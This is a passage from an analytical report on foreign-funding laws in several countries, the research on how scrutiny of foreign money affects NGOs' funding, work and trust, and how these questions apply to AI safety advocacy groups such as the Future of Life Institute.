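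The other law required foreign donors to get the government's consent before making a grant. A group that accepted an unapproved grant could be fined twice its value. Within a year, Georgia had moved from labelling foreign-funded groups to deciding whether they could receive foreign grants.

Russia's 2012 "foreign agent" law applied to non-profits that received foreign funding and engaged in loosely defined "political activity". Later amendments extended it to media and individuals. Under the 2022 law, the authorities can designate someone a foreign agent even if they have received no foreign money, if the authorities decide that the person is under foreign influence in some other way.

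The Justice Ministry adds names to the Russian register itself, so those listed have not necessarily admitted to anything. They must put a "foreign agent" notice on what they publish, including social media posts. They also can't hold public office, teach children or receive state funding for creative work. In *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights found that the 2012 law had violated the freedom of association of dozens of NGOs. The Council of Europe, the body to which the court belongs, had already expelled Russia, and the Russian parliament passed the broader law a few weeks after the ruling.

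A Russian researcher who wrote that military AI needs international limits could face a real risk under this law. The subject is political, and a conference invitation or a co-author abroad might be enough for the ministry to claim foreign influence. Refusing foreign grants would reduce the risk but not remove it.

### Britain, Australia and Canada

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme began on 1 July 2025 under the National Security Act 2023. People must register if a foreign power directs them to influence British elections, ministers, MPs or certain other public decisions. A stricter tier, which initially covered Russia and Iran, applies to almost any activity that those states direct in Britain.

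"Foreign power" in this scheme means a state, its agencies or a governing party. The Centre for the Governance of AI can therefore take money from Coefficient Giving and lobby British ministers without registering. The centre would have to register if the US government told it to press those ministers to weaken a bill. Under official guidance, funding alone does not amount to direction, but a government grant conditional on particular lobbying could.

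Australia's scheme covers more private advocacy. In 2018, Parliament narrowed the original bill to exclude ordinary foreign companies and individuals as foreign principals. But it kept "foreign political organisations", which include both political parties and organisations that exist primarily to pursue political objectives.

That definition has affected a group with an American private partner. In 2019 LibertyWorks, an Australian think tank, organised a conservative conference with the American Conservative Union, a lobby group. The Attorney-General's Department asked LibertyWorks for information about the arrangement. LibertyWorks challenged the scheme as a burden on political communication, but the High Court upheld the registration requirement in 2021.

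An Australian AI group could be in the same position if it held a campaign event on behalf of a foreign lobby group. FLI might not qualify as a foreign political organisation, because it also funds research and makes many grants. A foreign body that mainly campaigns for legislation, such as ControlAI, would fit the definition better. Even then, a donation alone would not put the Australian group in that position, because the group must be acting on the foreign body's behalf.

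Canada's parliament passed the Foreign Influence Transparency and Accountability Act in June 2024, but the government had to appoint a commissioner and write regulations before registration could start. The Act covers arrangements with foreign states and bodies linked to them, so it does not cover private foundations.

The Canadian scheme may nevertheless cover looser relationships than the British one, because it applies to work done "in association with" a foreign principal as well as under its direction. Suppose an institute in Montreal and the British government's AI Security Institute agreed to lobby Ottawa together for mandatory model testing. The Montreal institute might have to register in Canada even if it had received no money or orders from the British.

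## Does this scrutiny change what advocates can do?

Laws that restrict foreign money limit advocacy by reducing what groups can spend and pushing them towards safer subjects. The effect of scrutiny on a group's reputation is less certain. In an Israeli experiment, foreign funding made people think slightly worse of an organisation, but disagreement with its politics mattered about three times as much. There is little direct evidence of either effect on AI safety groups, and those that critics singled out in Brussels have continued to work there.

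Scrutiny can restrict a group's funding without reducing its access to officials, and vice versa. If a ministry refuses an institute a licence, the institute can't hire researchers, even if officials admire its work. A hostile article doesn't affect the institute's funds, but it may make an official less willing to meet its staff.

### Why governments pass these laws

Christensen and Weinstein (2013), in *Defunding Dissent*, used data from nearly 100 countries, along with case studies from East Africa and the former Soviet Union. They found that governments restrict foreign funding when they feel vulnerable to challengers at home, although fear of retaliation from abroad can hold them back. Dupuy, Ron and Prakash counted the laws in *Hands Off My Regime!* (2016) and found that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries had adopted one in two decades. Some of these countries banned foreign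 money for local groups outright, and others limited who could receive it and for what, according to OpenGlobalRights' *What drives the crackdown on NGOs, and how can it be stopped?*

Governments were also more likely to pass such laws after foreign aid had increased, especially around competitive elections or protests. This makes the laws' effects hard to measure, because a government that fears losing power may restrict foreign money, jail journalists and harass the opposition in the same year. If donors then leave, the law may be only part of the reason.

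These findings suggest that governments rarely target AI groups deliberately. An AI institute is more likely to fall under rules aimed at election monitors and human rights groups.

### What happens to the money

Foreign governments tend to give less aid after a country passes a law restricting NGOs. *Donor Responses to Civil Society Repression* (2025), a review of this research, reports that Christensen and Weinstein found an average fall of $25 million in bilateral aid (aid one country gives directly to another). Dupuy and Prakash (2018), in *Do Donors Reduce Bilateral Aid to Countries With Restrictive NGO Laws?*, found a 32% fall using data from 1993 to 2012. Neither study found a change in aid from multilateral bodies such as the World Bank, which mostly pay governments and so depend less on local non-profits.

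The effect on foreign aid also depends on what a law restricts. Chaudhry and Heiss, in *Are Donors Really Responding?*, compared 148 countries between 1981 and 2013. Aid fell by 30–40% after a new law restricting advocacy, but did not fall significantly when a government only made it harder for organisations to register. Donors also moved money within restrictive countries, from politically sensitive causes to less sensitive ones and from foreign organisations to domestic ones.

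The donors most committed to democracy and civil society cut their advocacy spending the most, by more than 70%, and it stayed low for several years. They continued to fund schools, health care and clean water. A foundation interested in AI could similarly keep funding digital literacy classes in India but drop its grants for policy research.

All these studies compare aid before and after a law, so they can't fully separate the law's effect from that of the political crisis around it. The 70% fall stays about the same size after adjusting for declining press freedom and less fair elections, which makes the law a more likely cause but doesn't prove it.

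The studies have two bigger gaps when applied to AI advocacy. They measure aid from governments, whereas most AI safety money comes from private donors, who have no diplomatic relations to protect. Their data also ends before India's 2020 amendments and 2026 rules.

Research on private donors is less consistent. In one experiment, Chaudhry and Heiss found that people offered more money to a charity after learning that a foreign government had restricted it, particularly if the charity was privately funded and worked on human rights. *Navigating Hostility* (Chaudhry, Dotson and Heiss, 2025) later found that news of a crackdown made American donors less likely to choose a charity. Neither experiment tested large foundations, which supply most of the money for AI safety and can take legal advice before they give.

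### What happens to the work

From 2009, a strict Ethiopian law required organisations working on rights to raise 90% of their money inside the country. Most had relied almost entirely on foreign aid. According to *Donor Responses to Civil Society Repression*, the number of local NGOs fell by a quarter within two years, and the number of human rights groups by 90%. Some of the missing groups may already have been inactive, but only about one in ten of the 125 human rights groups operating when the law passed registered under the new rules. The Carnegie Endowment's *Civil Society Under Assault* describes how the authorities also pushed NGOs out of rights work and into delivering services.

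*Why Donors Donate*, an earlier draft of *Navigating Hostility*, cites research showing that some organisations with broad missions in Bangladesh and Zambia gave up advocacy and kept their service work. An AI institute that also teaches coding could do the same, but a group that exists only to campaign for an AI law would have no other work to continue.

Hostile rhetoric can have a similar effect even without a new law. In a survey experiment in Cambodia, Uganda and Serbia, NGO leaders were less willing to work in a community, or to cooperate with its authorities, if officials there attacked NGOs. The experiment measured what leaders said they would do, which may differ from what they do when a grant is at stake. In a 2011 survey of 1,473 people from NGOs with foreign funding, 37% said the greatest risk of taking money for democracy work was being called an agent or stooge of outsiders.

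The evidence from India is mainly individual cases, such as that of the Centre for Policy Research, and official totals of cancellations that don't give the reasons. Nobody appears to have compared what Indian think tanks published before and after the 2020 amendments, which would be a more direct test of self-censorship.

### Whether foreign money costs a group trust

*Foreign Agents?* (Efrat and Yair, 2024) reports a January 2023 experiment in Israel on how foreign funding affects public opinion of NGOs. The researchers gave 2,613 people randomly assigned versions of a short text about NGOs, with three real examples. The examples were either liberal or conservative, and the text attributed most of the funding to European governments, the US government, foreign private donors or Israeli citizens. The researchers then asked, among other things, whether NGOs promote foreign interests and whether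 the law should bar them from parliamentary committee meetings.

On a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 the most hostile, people rated locally funded NGOs at 0.48 and foreign-funded ones at 0.54, a small difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Foreign funding had no effect on support for government restrictions, which was 0.61 in both cases.

Politics had a much larger effect. Right-wing respondents rated conservative NGOs at 0.47 and liberal ones at 0.65, while left-wing respondents rated liberal NGOs at 0.35 and conservative ones at 0.50. Both groups also wanted tighter restrictions on the NGOs they disagreed with.

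Efrat and Yair also found that Israeli respondents judged liberal NGOs almost identically whether the money came from a foreign government or from foreign private donors, although British and Canadian law treats these sources very differently. AI safety groups therefore can't assume that people will be reassured to hear that their foreign donors are private.

The experiment may understate the damage scrutiny does. Israeli politicians had been attacking foreign-funded NGOs for years, so many respondents had probably made up their minds before reading the text. The text was also a single paragraph, which is much weaker than a long campaign. And the respondents were members of the public, while AI safety groups depend mostly on officials' trust.

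Secret help from a foreign government seems to do more harm. When Americans and Canadians read that a foreign country had covertly backed protests against an oil pipeline, the share strongly in favour of arresting the protesters rose by about seven percentage points in the United States and eight in Canada. Their views on environmental policy did not change. If people reacted the same way to an AI group, the group would lose support, but support for regulating AI would not fall.

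Official labels may also matter. Bellona (2017), an environmental group affected by Russia's "foreign agent" law, reports a Russian poll in which 57% of people said the term aroused suspicion and fear when applied to an NGO. The poll doesn't show what those people would have thought of the same NGOs without the label.

Polling in Georgia has a similar limit but is consistent with the Israeli finding about politics. *Georgians are growing more skeptical of NGO activity* reports that in 2024, 71% of Georgians who fully distrusted the EU also fully distrusted NGOs, compared with 18% of those who fully trusted the EU.

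### How experts react to a conflict of interest

Officials who read policy papers for a living may react more like academics than like the general public. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2024) asked economists and a representative sample of Americans how much they would trust a finding after learning that its author had a conflict of interest. Trust in economics papers fell by 30% on average, and by 25% among the most eminent economists.

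| What people learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The author received a $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
| The author received $1 million | −44% |
| The author had been an expert witness for a private plaintiff | −28% |
| The author had been an expert witness for the US Justice Department | −15% |
| The result suited the author's political ideology | −17% |
| A company supplied the data and could review the paper | −52% |
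| A company supplied the data but gave up its right to review | +12% |

A fee a hundred times larger reduced trust by only seven more percentage points. If the same is true of think tanks, taking a smaller grant from a controversial donor would do little to protect their credibility. A written promise that the donor can't review the work might protect it much more.

None of these authors was a lobbyist, and the study did not test foreign funding. Most of the conflicts involved a financial stake, whereas donors to AI safety usually have strong convictions about the subject. That is closer to the political conflict in the table, although some donors also hold shares in AI companies.

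### Whether disclosure helps

Chaudhry and colleagues tested openness and funding sources together. They showed 1,016 Americans who give to charity sets of three imaginary organisations and asked which one, if any, they would support. Someone choosing at random would pick each organisation 25% of the time.

In *Why Donors Donate*, people were 10.3 percentage points more likely to choose an organisation described as financially transparent. Depending on a few wealthy donors instead of many small ones lowered an organisation's chances of being chosen by 4.2 points, criticism from the host government lowered them by 7, and a crackdown lowered them by 10.4. People therefore chose a transparent organisation under a crackdown about as often as a secretive one on friendly terms with its government.

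This is encouraging for AI safety groups, many of which rely on a few rich donors. But participants in the experiment read only that an organisation "engages in transparency", and were not shown a donor's name that they could object to.

A survey of 1,580 people in Britain came closer to testing that. It asked about research funded by the tobacco company Philip Morris, by a foundation funded by the industry, and by the charity Cancer Research UK. *The UK public's trust in tobacco industry involvement in science* reports that people trusted the foundation more before they understood where its money came from. Disclosure can therefore hurt a group whose donor is unpopular, and an intermediary funder can protect the group until someone checks where the intermediary's money comes from.

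Most AI safety groups probably have more to gain than lose from naming their donors, because few donors are as unpopular as tobacco companies. Voters also think less of a campaign group when they learn that it hides its donors.

Many think tanks also don't disclose their funding. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reported that 35% of the North American think tanks it surveyed disclosed their funding sources, compared with 67% in Asia. Of the 50 leading American think tanks, 18 disclosed nothing about their funding. Transparify's *Citizens Demand Think Tank Transparency, Too* cited a poll in which only a fifth of Americans trusted think tanks and 56% didn't know whether to. Transparify, which campaigns for disclosure, concedes that openness doesn't guarantee trust.

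### AI safety groups in Brussels after the criticism

The drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is some evidence of whether safety groups kept their access. Drafting began in 2024, after Politico and the European AI & Society Fund had criticised the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited civil society groups, academics and other independent experts to take part alongside the companies. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*.

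The process had so many participants that taking part is little evidence of a group's standing. The companies developing the models had better access because the European Commission also invited them to separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, which informed each round of drafting. When the third draft came out in March 2025, the Commission said the chairs also planned to invite civil society groups to additional workshops.

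Groups that took part could still fail to influence the outcome, whether or not anyone had questioned their funding. In 5Rights Foundation's letter *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), civil society participants complained that the third draft had moved risks to fundamental rights and risks from child sexual abuse material into a voluntary appendix.

There are a few signs that the criticised groups stayed active. FLI was still lobbying the EU in 2024, with at least as many people as in 2022. In August 2025 Farrell and Emborg, who worked for Pour Demain and FLI, published a guide to the finished code. The guide shows that both groups were following the code closely, but not how much contact they had with the people who wrote it.

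The code was finished before MLex reported on effective altruists in the AI Office in March 2026, so it can't show how officials reacted to that article. Eight months after the article, two MEPs signed a letter with The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The MEPs may already have been sympathetic, and their signatures are not evidence about the AI Office's staff, who have more reason to be careful. Nobody appears to have compared these groups' meetings with officials before and after the critical coverage.

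No AI safety group is known to have lost a donor or changed its structure because of the criticism in Brussels. The Survival and Flourishing Fund still recommended a grant to the Centre for the Governance of AI after Senator Ted Cruz's 2024 letter about the group. Vitalik Buterin did distance himself from FLI in 2026, but he did so because of its political turn, and FLI kept his money. These are only anecdotes, and they wouldn't include a donor who quietly decided not to renew a grant.

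### How groups respond, and what it costs them

Advocates can name donors even when the rules don't require it, as The Future Society did with a contributor that EU rules allowed it to leave out. Naming donors takes little staff time, but it gives critics material and may put off people who want to give anonymously. A group that names only its intermediary funder may look evasive when a journalist finds the person behind that funder.

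FLI refuses company money, which leaves it more dependent on a few wealthy donors. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies and civil society, accepts corporate donations. *Regulating Reality* (2025), by a Partnership on AI employee, says in its funding statement that the non-profit's main corporate funding is always for general running costs, so that no company can steer a particular programme. Accepting company money on these terms keeps more funding available than refusing it would, but a company can still stop giving if it dislikes the results.

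**Finding local donors.** Domestic funding avoids the objection to foreign money and, in India, the need for a licence to receive it. But local donors are hard to find for political work. *Donor Responses to Civil Society Repression* notes that people in poorer countries often prefer to support health, education and poverty relief, and that local philanthropists may fear retribution if they fund anything contentious. The Centre for Policy Research ended up relying largely on the governments whose work it studies.

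A university can give researchers a respected employer and more distance from a donor. But university affiliation doesn't exempt a lobbying campaign from FARA, because the law's academic exemption doesn't cover political work. It also doesn't prevent press scrutiny, as Politico's reporting on Georgetown showed.

Some NGOs have changed their legal form to escape restrictions, either by setting up affiliates or by becoming companies. An Indian AI institute could become a consultancy and charge foreign clients for testing models, because ordinary business fees aren't foreign contributions. But its most likely customers are the AI companies it wants the government to regulate.

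Groups have also fought restrictive bills before they became law. In Kyrgyzstan, local NGOs and the American organisation Freedom House helped defeat a foreign-agent bill in 2016. Kenyan groups resisted a plan to cap foreign funding at 15%. In both countries, legislators who opposed the restrictions pointed to what foreign money paid for, such as health care, farming and economic development. Voters would not miss an AI policy institute's work as quickly, so it would need to campaign alongside charities that work in areas like these.

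## When is foreign money a good reason to distrust an argument?

Foreign money is a good reason to check an argument more carefully, but rarely a good reason to reject it. It matters most when a donor can shape what a group says and the audience can't check whether it's right. The donor's nationality usually matters less than how much control the donor has, how easily outsiders can identify the donor, and how much of the field depends on the donor's money.

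### The case for scrutiny

Citizens should control the laws they live under, even when a donor means well. The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings explained in a podcast interview, Examining Ethics' *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022), how philanthropy can help people and still move decisions from voters to donors. In her example, the Gates Foundation offered to support American states' applications for federal education money if they adopted its priorities for schools. The rich donor's preferences affected what the states chose, although nobody took a bribe and the states presumably wanted better schools. She thinks the main danger with a foreign donor is that responsibility for public decisions shifts to outsiders whom nobody in the country has authorised.

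India's Supreme Court made a similar argument about sovereignty when it upheld the 2020 amendments to the FCRA. JURIST reported that the court said an uncontrolled flow of foreign donations could affect the country's sovereignty, integrity and public order.

A few donors can also fill a field with one view of risk. The political theorist Rob Reich argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that foundations have unusually little accountability. They answer to neither voters nor customers, and grantees who want another grant rarely criticise them. American taxpayers also subsidise these gifts. In Reich's example, a $1,000 donation cost a high earner only $610 at 2017 tax rates. If that donation went to a charity that lobbies in Brussels, the US Treasury would lose $390 on a cause that neither American taxpayers nor European voters had chosen.

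Donors can influence what researchers say without giving orders. In *No such thing as a free donation*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) studied 45 of the world's leading think tanks and found that practically all of them took money from nuclear weapons contractors or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. In interviews, staff described censoring themselves. One grant manager said recipients know they may lose their funding if they are "very disloyal". Because almost every think tank in the sample took such money, there was no unfunded group for comparison, so the evidence of an effect depends on the interviews. Still, the same thing could easily happen in AI policy, where a researcher who thinks catastrophic risk is exaggerated may struggle to find a salary.

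This matters more when officials lack expertise. The Commission's unit for evaluating AI models had only 36 staff when enforcement began. A busy official may rely on whoever arrives with a clear explanation and a draft amendment. If donors pay for ten experts on catastrophic risk and one on biased hiring software, the official can check every paper those experts write and still not notice that hiring software has received too little attention.

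Finally, the public can't hold a donor to account without knowing who the donor is. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, a study of the 50 most prominent American think tanks, found that 34% of the think-tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee between 2021 and 2024 came from organisations that disclosed no donors.

Secrecy can hide direct payment for research. In 2016 the Center for a New American Security received $250,000 for a private report on an arms-control arrangement that was hindering the United Arab Emirates from importing drones. According to emails reported by The Intercept, the think tank's chief executive sent the Emirati ambassador a proposal and asked whether it was what he had in mind. The ambassador later praised the report for pushing the debate "in the right direction". In 2020 the United States announced plans to sell the country armed drones,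 but that doesn't show that the report influenced the decision. The Quincy Institute thinks such arrangements are rare, and that think tanks more often soften or leave out views that might offend their donors.

### Where an argument comes from and whether it is true

Foreign money is not a good reason to distrust an argument that the audience can check, because an argument's source doesn't settle whether it is true. For example, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) told legislators that small firms can't repair faults in a large model they buy from someone else. An engineer can assess that claim without knowing who funds FLI.

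Foreign money is a stronger reason to distrust an argument when readers have to rely on the author's judgement. Suppose an institute would publish a warning about a model 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 30% of the time if it weren't. A reader who was 50% confident of the danger should be 75% confident after seeing the warning. Now suppose that, to please a donor, the institute would publish the warning 80% of the time even if the model weren't dangerous. The same reader should then be only 53% confident. The donor's influence makes the warning very weak evidence of danger, but it gives the reader no reason to go below the original 50%.

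Publishing the tests so that others can repeat them solves much of this problem, because readers no longer have to trust the institute's motives. Contact with a donor also doesn't prove that an author changed an argument to please the donor. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, let the same Emirati ambassador comment on a draft report about Iran. According to the Quincy Institute, the author accepted some of his smaller suggestions but kept her main argument.

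Checking individual papers doesn't solve the problem of one donor funding most of the papers in a field. If several groups with the same funder agree, an official shouldn't count them as several independent opinions. The same applies to FLI and The Future Society, because FLI was partly funding The Future Society while both lobbied on the AI Act.

### Whether outsiders have a claim to be heard

AI developed in one country affects people in others. A model trained in California could help someone attack a hospital in Delhi, and a European law that changes how developers test their models could protect Americans too. A Californian who cares about the AI Act is therefore not simply interfering in other people's business.

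Saunders-Hastings offers some support for this reply, because she worries most about people who are strongly affected by a decision but have little say in it. But the same concern counts against large donors. Someone in Nairobi may have as much at stake as Dustin Moskovitz, but can't pay for a team of lobbyists in Brussels. Everyone affected has a claim to be heard, and the richest have no greater claim than the rest. Opening official consultations to foreigners would meet that claim more fairly than relying on donors to choose who speaks.

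Foreign money can also help a country's own citizens speak. The researchers who lost their jobs at the Centre for Policy Research mostly worked on Indian problems, and the centre's foreign grants had supported views that some officials disliked. Saunders-Hastings acknowledges that real governments often ignore people's interests, so she doesn't want to give them full control of philanthropy. Reich likewise thinks foundations can support pluralism by counterbalancing government orthodoxy, according to Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*.

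Reich's other defence of foundations fits AI safety particularly well. Politicians need results before the next election and companies need profits, but a foundation can spend decades on a problem that may never arise. Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, long before most governments took an interest. Reich calls this work "discovery" and thinks a successful project should then seek public support and become the government's responsibility. For example, Andrew Carnegie helped build more than 1,500 American libraries between 1911 and 1917, on condition that towns contributed public money each year, and the towns later took them over.

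By that standard, donors had a good case for funding early research on how to test dangerous models. Their case for funding campaigns is weaker now that governments have begun to test models themselves. A campaign for a particular law isn't an experiment that the public can try and then reject. Reich also wants large foundations to have outside experts or grant recipients review their strategies. An AI safety funder that did so should include people who doubt its view of the risks, since reviewers from its own circle would probably miss the same things it does.

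### The critics' own foreign money

Technology companies that lobby in Brussels and Delhi are often foreign too, and in Brussels they spend far more than safety groups. In India, the FCRA does not stop them from commissioning policy papers.

European digital-rights groups also depend partly on American fortunes, as the European AI & Society Fund reported about its own grantees in 2023. Nobody appears to have published what share of their income is American, so it isn't clear whether they depend on it as much as FLI or The Future Society does.

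This is a good reply to anyone who objects only to the American money behind safety groups. It doesn't show that either side deserves trust, because both sides' funding could be a problem. The Fund asks donors to keep civil society "free from corporate ties", and FLI gives a similar reason for refusing company money. If private philanthropy makes one side independent, critics need a further reason to say it corrupts the other.

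Foreign money could be a good reason to distrust an argument when it comes from only a few sources. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *Standing up for safeguards* (2026), the Fund has worked with 20 funders since 2020 to give €13.6 million to groups in 27 countries. FLI spent more than that on its own work worldwide in 2025, and almost all of its money comes from one gift. The Fund's grantees have other income, so these figures don't compare the two movements. But a group with many funders can risk offending one of them, and a field with many funders is more likely to include people who disagree.

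The comparison with companies also has limits. Officials know that Google wants to protect its business and can allow for that. A charity usually claims to speak for the public interest, and officials need to know more about the charity to judge that claim.

### The right to receive foreign money

Clément Voule, then the UN's independent expert on peaceful assembly and association, wrote in *Access to resources* (2022) that freedom of association includes a right to seek and use foreign funds. He based this mainly on Article 22 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds India and most other countries.

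The treaty allows a government to restrict this right in order to protect national security, public order, public health, morals or other people's rights. Voule explained that the law must be precise enough for people to know what it forbids, and that the government must show a real threat and use the least intrusive measure that would work. He concluded that requiring permission before a group can accept foreign money fails this test. He also criticised the FCRA's references to the "public interest" and the state's "economic interest" as too vague.

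In 2022, India's Supreme Court took a much narrower view of the right, holding that nobody has a "vested right" to accept a foreign donation. ICNL's *Freedom of Association and India's FCRA* (2022) criticised the judges for reaching that conclusion without properly interpreting the right to form associations. Voule's report doesn't bind Indian courts, so an institute in Bengaluru that cites it could still be denied foreign funding.

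The Court of Justice of the European Union (2020) took a position between these two. It held that a member state may regulate donations from outside the EU more strictly than donations from other member states, because countries outside the EU don't share its rules and supervision. France could therefore have some grounds for treating a Californian grant differently from an Estonian one. But Hungary lost its case partly because it had shown only that foreign funding rose from €228 million in 2010 to €565 million in 2015, not that the money had done harm. Critics who cite only the size of AI safety grants haven't shown harm either.

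A later opinion from the same court accepted more of the case for scrutiny. In *Advocate General Kokott* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), Juliane Kokott, who advises the judges, agreed that governments may legitimately act against political influence work done for foreign states and other foreign actors. But she thought some of the Sovereignty Protection Office's powers were disproportionate, and wrote that the threat of an accusatory report could lead journalists to censor themselves.

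The right to receive foreign funding is a strong argument against licences and bans, but it doesn't oblige anyone to believe what a funded group says. Journalists can investigate a lawful grant, and officials can ask about it. Compulsory disclosure is harder to judge. Voule considers public disclosure of a group's finances a severe restriction, but notes that legal experts have accepted it for political parties and for organisations formally engaged in paid lobbying. The EU register fits that exception fairly well when it covers a safety group's professional lobbyists, but a law requiring every small research institute to publish its donors might not.

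### Four questions to ask

These arguments suggest four questions for deciding how much a group's funding should affect trust in what it says:

1. **Does the donor direct the work?** Instructions, a right to approve drafts or a grant that depends on a particular conclusion are all good reasons for distrust. A donor's seat on the board is a weaker sign.
2. **Is the donor named?** The name should be that of the ultimate donor, because an intermediary funder may reveal very little.
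3. **Would the group's position differ without the money?** It helps to know whether the group held its view before the grant, whether it ever contradicts the donor and whether groups with other funders agree with it.
4. **Are all sides held to the same standard?** A critic who asks about funding only when the group is an opponent may still have the facts right, but readers should look for what the critic has left out.

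A think tank can name its donors without revealing where the money originally came from. The Quincy Institute rates think tanks from zero to five stars, based on whether they publish a donor list each year, name everyone who gives $10,000 or more and state exact amounts. A think tank could earn all five stars by listing a large grant from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, even though readers would still not know whose money it was.

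The Quincy Institute's proposed disclosure law would also miss most AI safety funding, because it would cover companies and governments but not private individuals or foundations. The institute campaigns against militarised American foreign policy, so it concentrated on foreign governments and defence contractors.

### A private donor: the Future of Life Institute

On the evidence available, Vitalik Buterin doesn't direct FLI. He gave his money without conditions and later distanced himself from its politics. Jaan Tallinn has more control because he is one of FLI's five directors. His past investment in Anthropic is a fair reason to look closely at any FLI proposal that would help that company.

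FLI names both men, though its German lobbying entry mentions the Lightcone Foundation instead of Buterin.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) would probably have taken a similar position on the AI Act without Buterin's gift. It was funding AI safety research years earlier, and many scholars with no apparent tie to his money also wanted the law to cover general-purpose models. The gift made a much bigger difference to how often officials heard that position, because FLI's small donors give far too little to pay for its lobbying in Brussels.

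Officials therefore have little reason to reject FLI's arguments because of its funding. But they shouldn't treat its prominence as a sign of public support, and they have good reason to make time for groups that can't afford a Brussels office. Critics who take American foundation money should answer the same questions as FLI about whether funders direct their work and whether they disclose the funding.

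FLI also shows the limits of a remedy that Saunders-Hastings suggested to Examining Ethics. She would allow tax deductions only for unrestricted gifts, to reduce donors' control. Buterin's gift was unrestricted, but the resulting endowment leaves FLI with little need of anyone's support, so reducing a donor's control doesn't automatically give control to the people a law affects.

### Alleged state direction: the Singham network

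Neville Roy Singham, an American based in Shanghai, is accused of funding opposition to data centres on China's behalf. His case would be much more serious if the accusation were true. The public evidence suggests he may influence the groups he is accused of funding, but it doesn't show that the Chinese government directs them.

Singham's name is public, but that wouldn't be adequate disclosure if he were passing on a government's money or instructions, because the government's role, the most important fact about the funding, would still be hidden.

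It is hard to tell whether the groups would hold the same views without him. Many Americans who have never received his money oppose data centres because of electricity prices, so a group's opposition alone is poor evidence of his influence. A sudden change of position after a payment, or a campaign that followed private instructions, would be much better evidence.

How much distrust is reasonable also depends on how easily others can check the claim. If one of these groups says a data centre will raise household bills, a regulator can check local electricity rates. But most readers have to rely on the group's judgement when it says Chinese officials sincerely want to cooperate on AI safety. Proof that Beijing directed the group would be a good reason to give that judgement very little weight.

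People who accuse others of serving foreign funders should apply the same standard to every foreign government. The Quincy Institute found that Britain gave leading American think tanks $15.5 million over five years, almost as much as the $16.7 million from the United Arab Emirates. The institute also criticised members of Congress who accused the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, of acting for China. Those members cited the group's friendly dealings with Chinese officials but produced no evidence that it was anyone's agent.

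An email from a Chinese official asking Singham's groups to campaign against data centres would be a different kind of evidence. The groups would probably have to register under FARA, and legislators would have good reason to distrust them. Legislators would still need electricity data to find out whether data centres raise people's bills.
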